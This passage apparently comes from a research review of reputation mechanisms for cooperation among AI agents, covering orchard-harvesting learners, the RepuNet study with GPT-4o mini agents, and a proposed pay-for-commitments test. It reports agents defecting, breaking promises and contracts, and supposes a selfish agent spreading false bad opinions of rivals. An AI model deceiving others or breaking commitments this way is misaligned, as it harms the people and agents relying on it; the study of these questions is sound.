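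Without reputation, average income peaked at about 67 apples and then fell to about 50 as agents learned to strip the orchard. With reputation, average income rose above 110 whether agents shared opinions with everyone, shared them locally or kept them private. Sharing with everyone led to the highest income and the most sustainable harvesting, and agents also aimed their beams more accurately at those with bad reputations. But income was less equal than without reputation, and agents spent slightly more time out of play than in the other two versions. Sharing opinions locally preserved equality and most of the gain in sustainability.

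Wu suggests that when everyone knows which agents have bad reputations, those agents may be hit so often that they cannot recover. The experiment did not test this, but the scoring rules make it plausible. An agent can earn a good mark only if someone sees it leave one of the last two apples, which is impossible while it is out of play and probably rare in a well-stocked orchard. Unlike SPIRE's scores, opinions also do not fade with time. If bad marks faded, the team might keep the benefits of wide sharing with less inequality.

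All the agents shared their opinions honestly, but a selfish agent could spread bad opinions of its competitors to get others to exclude them.

### Language-model agents that judge one another

Language-model agents don't have to learn the value of a good reputation by trial and error, because their training data describes it. They still fail to cooperate in many simulations. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that built LR2, gave such agents a reputation system called RepuNet.

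After each meeting, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner and gives it a score from −1 to 1. It also writes and scores an assessment of how it thinks others see it. It then decides whether to gossip about the partner and whether to stay connected to it. The language model makes all these decisions in response to prompts, without a formula. The main experiments used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Some agents began with instructions to care about the group and others with instructions to put themselves first.

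The researchers tested three situations:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets nothing.
- **Energy saving:** agents decide whether to join a voluntary program that helps everyone but is inconvenient for those who take part.
- **Investment:** an agent proposes how it will divide the proceeds if another invests with it. The money doubles, and the agent can then keep its promise or break it.

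The table shows average cooperation over the last five rounds in five runs. In the investment game, cooperation is the share of investments that succeeded.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Cooperation depended mostly on direct experience, since removing gossip made little difference. Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20 percent without reputation, but it did so only when gossip was also missing. The results without reputation also varied widely, with a margin of 34 percentage points in the investment game.

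Agents connected with well-rated partners and cut ties with badly rated ones. An agent with a bad reputation could therefore lose income because fewer others wanted to deal with it, as in the market simulated by Hahn and colleagues. Nobody reduced its pay for its remaining dealings. This exclusion by individual partners makes recovery difficult.

About 90 percent of the gossip was positive, which makes it a weak way to warn agents about unreliable partners. To avoid such a partner, an agent needs to hear about the partner's broken promises, and it learns little about those from praise for other agents.

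It is also unclear how far the agents were responding to incentives. RepuNet repeatedly prompts them about reputation, which may remind them to behave well even if they expect no loss from behaving badly. The agents without RepuNet did not get these prompts. To separate the two explanations, researchers could keep the prompts but hide reputations from other agents, so that a bad reputation would have no consequences. If cooperation stayed high, most of it would be due to the prompts.

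### The missing test of pay

None of these experiments paid a language-model agent according to its record of kept commitments. The investment game comes closest, because an agent in it makes a promise, can break it and may lose later business as a result. But the loss depends on what each partner decides, so the agent cannot know in advance how much it will lose by breaking a promise.

A direct test would have agents promise to do a task and then give them a better offer for the same hour. Some agents' prompts would say that each default lowers their later pay by a stated formula, while others' would say that the team keeps the same record but does not use it to set pay. If the first group defaulted less but still accepted offers large enough to make up for the lost pay, this would show that the agents were taking the money into account. If both groups defaulted equally rarely, the record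 alone would have been enough to discourage defaults.

In such a test, a language-model agent could read the pay rule, so unlike the reinforcement learners, it would not have to default many times to learn what a default costs. It would still have to calculate that cost correctly and apply the result to every new offer. The agents in the catering experiment broke contracts even when these were easy to fulfill, which suggests that a clear rule may not be enough.
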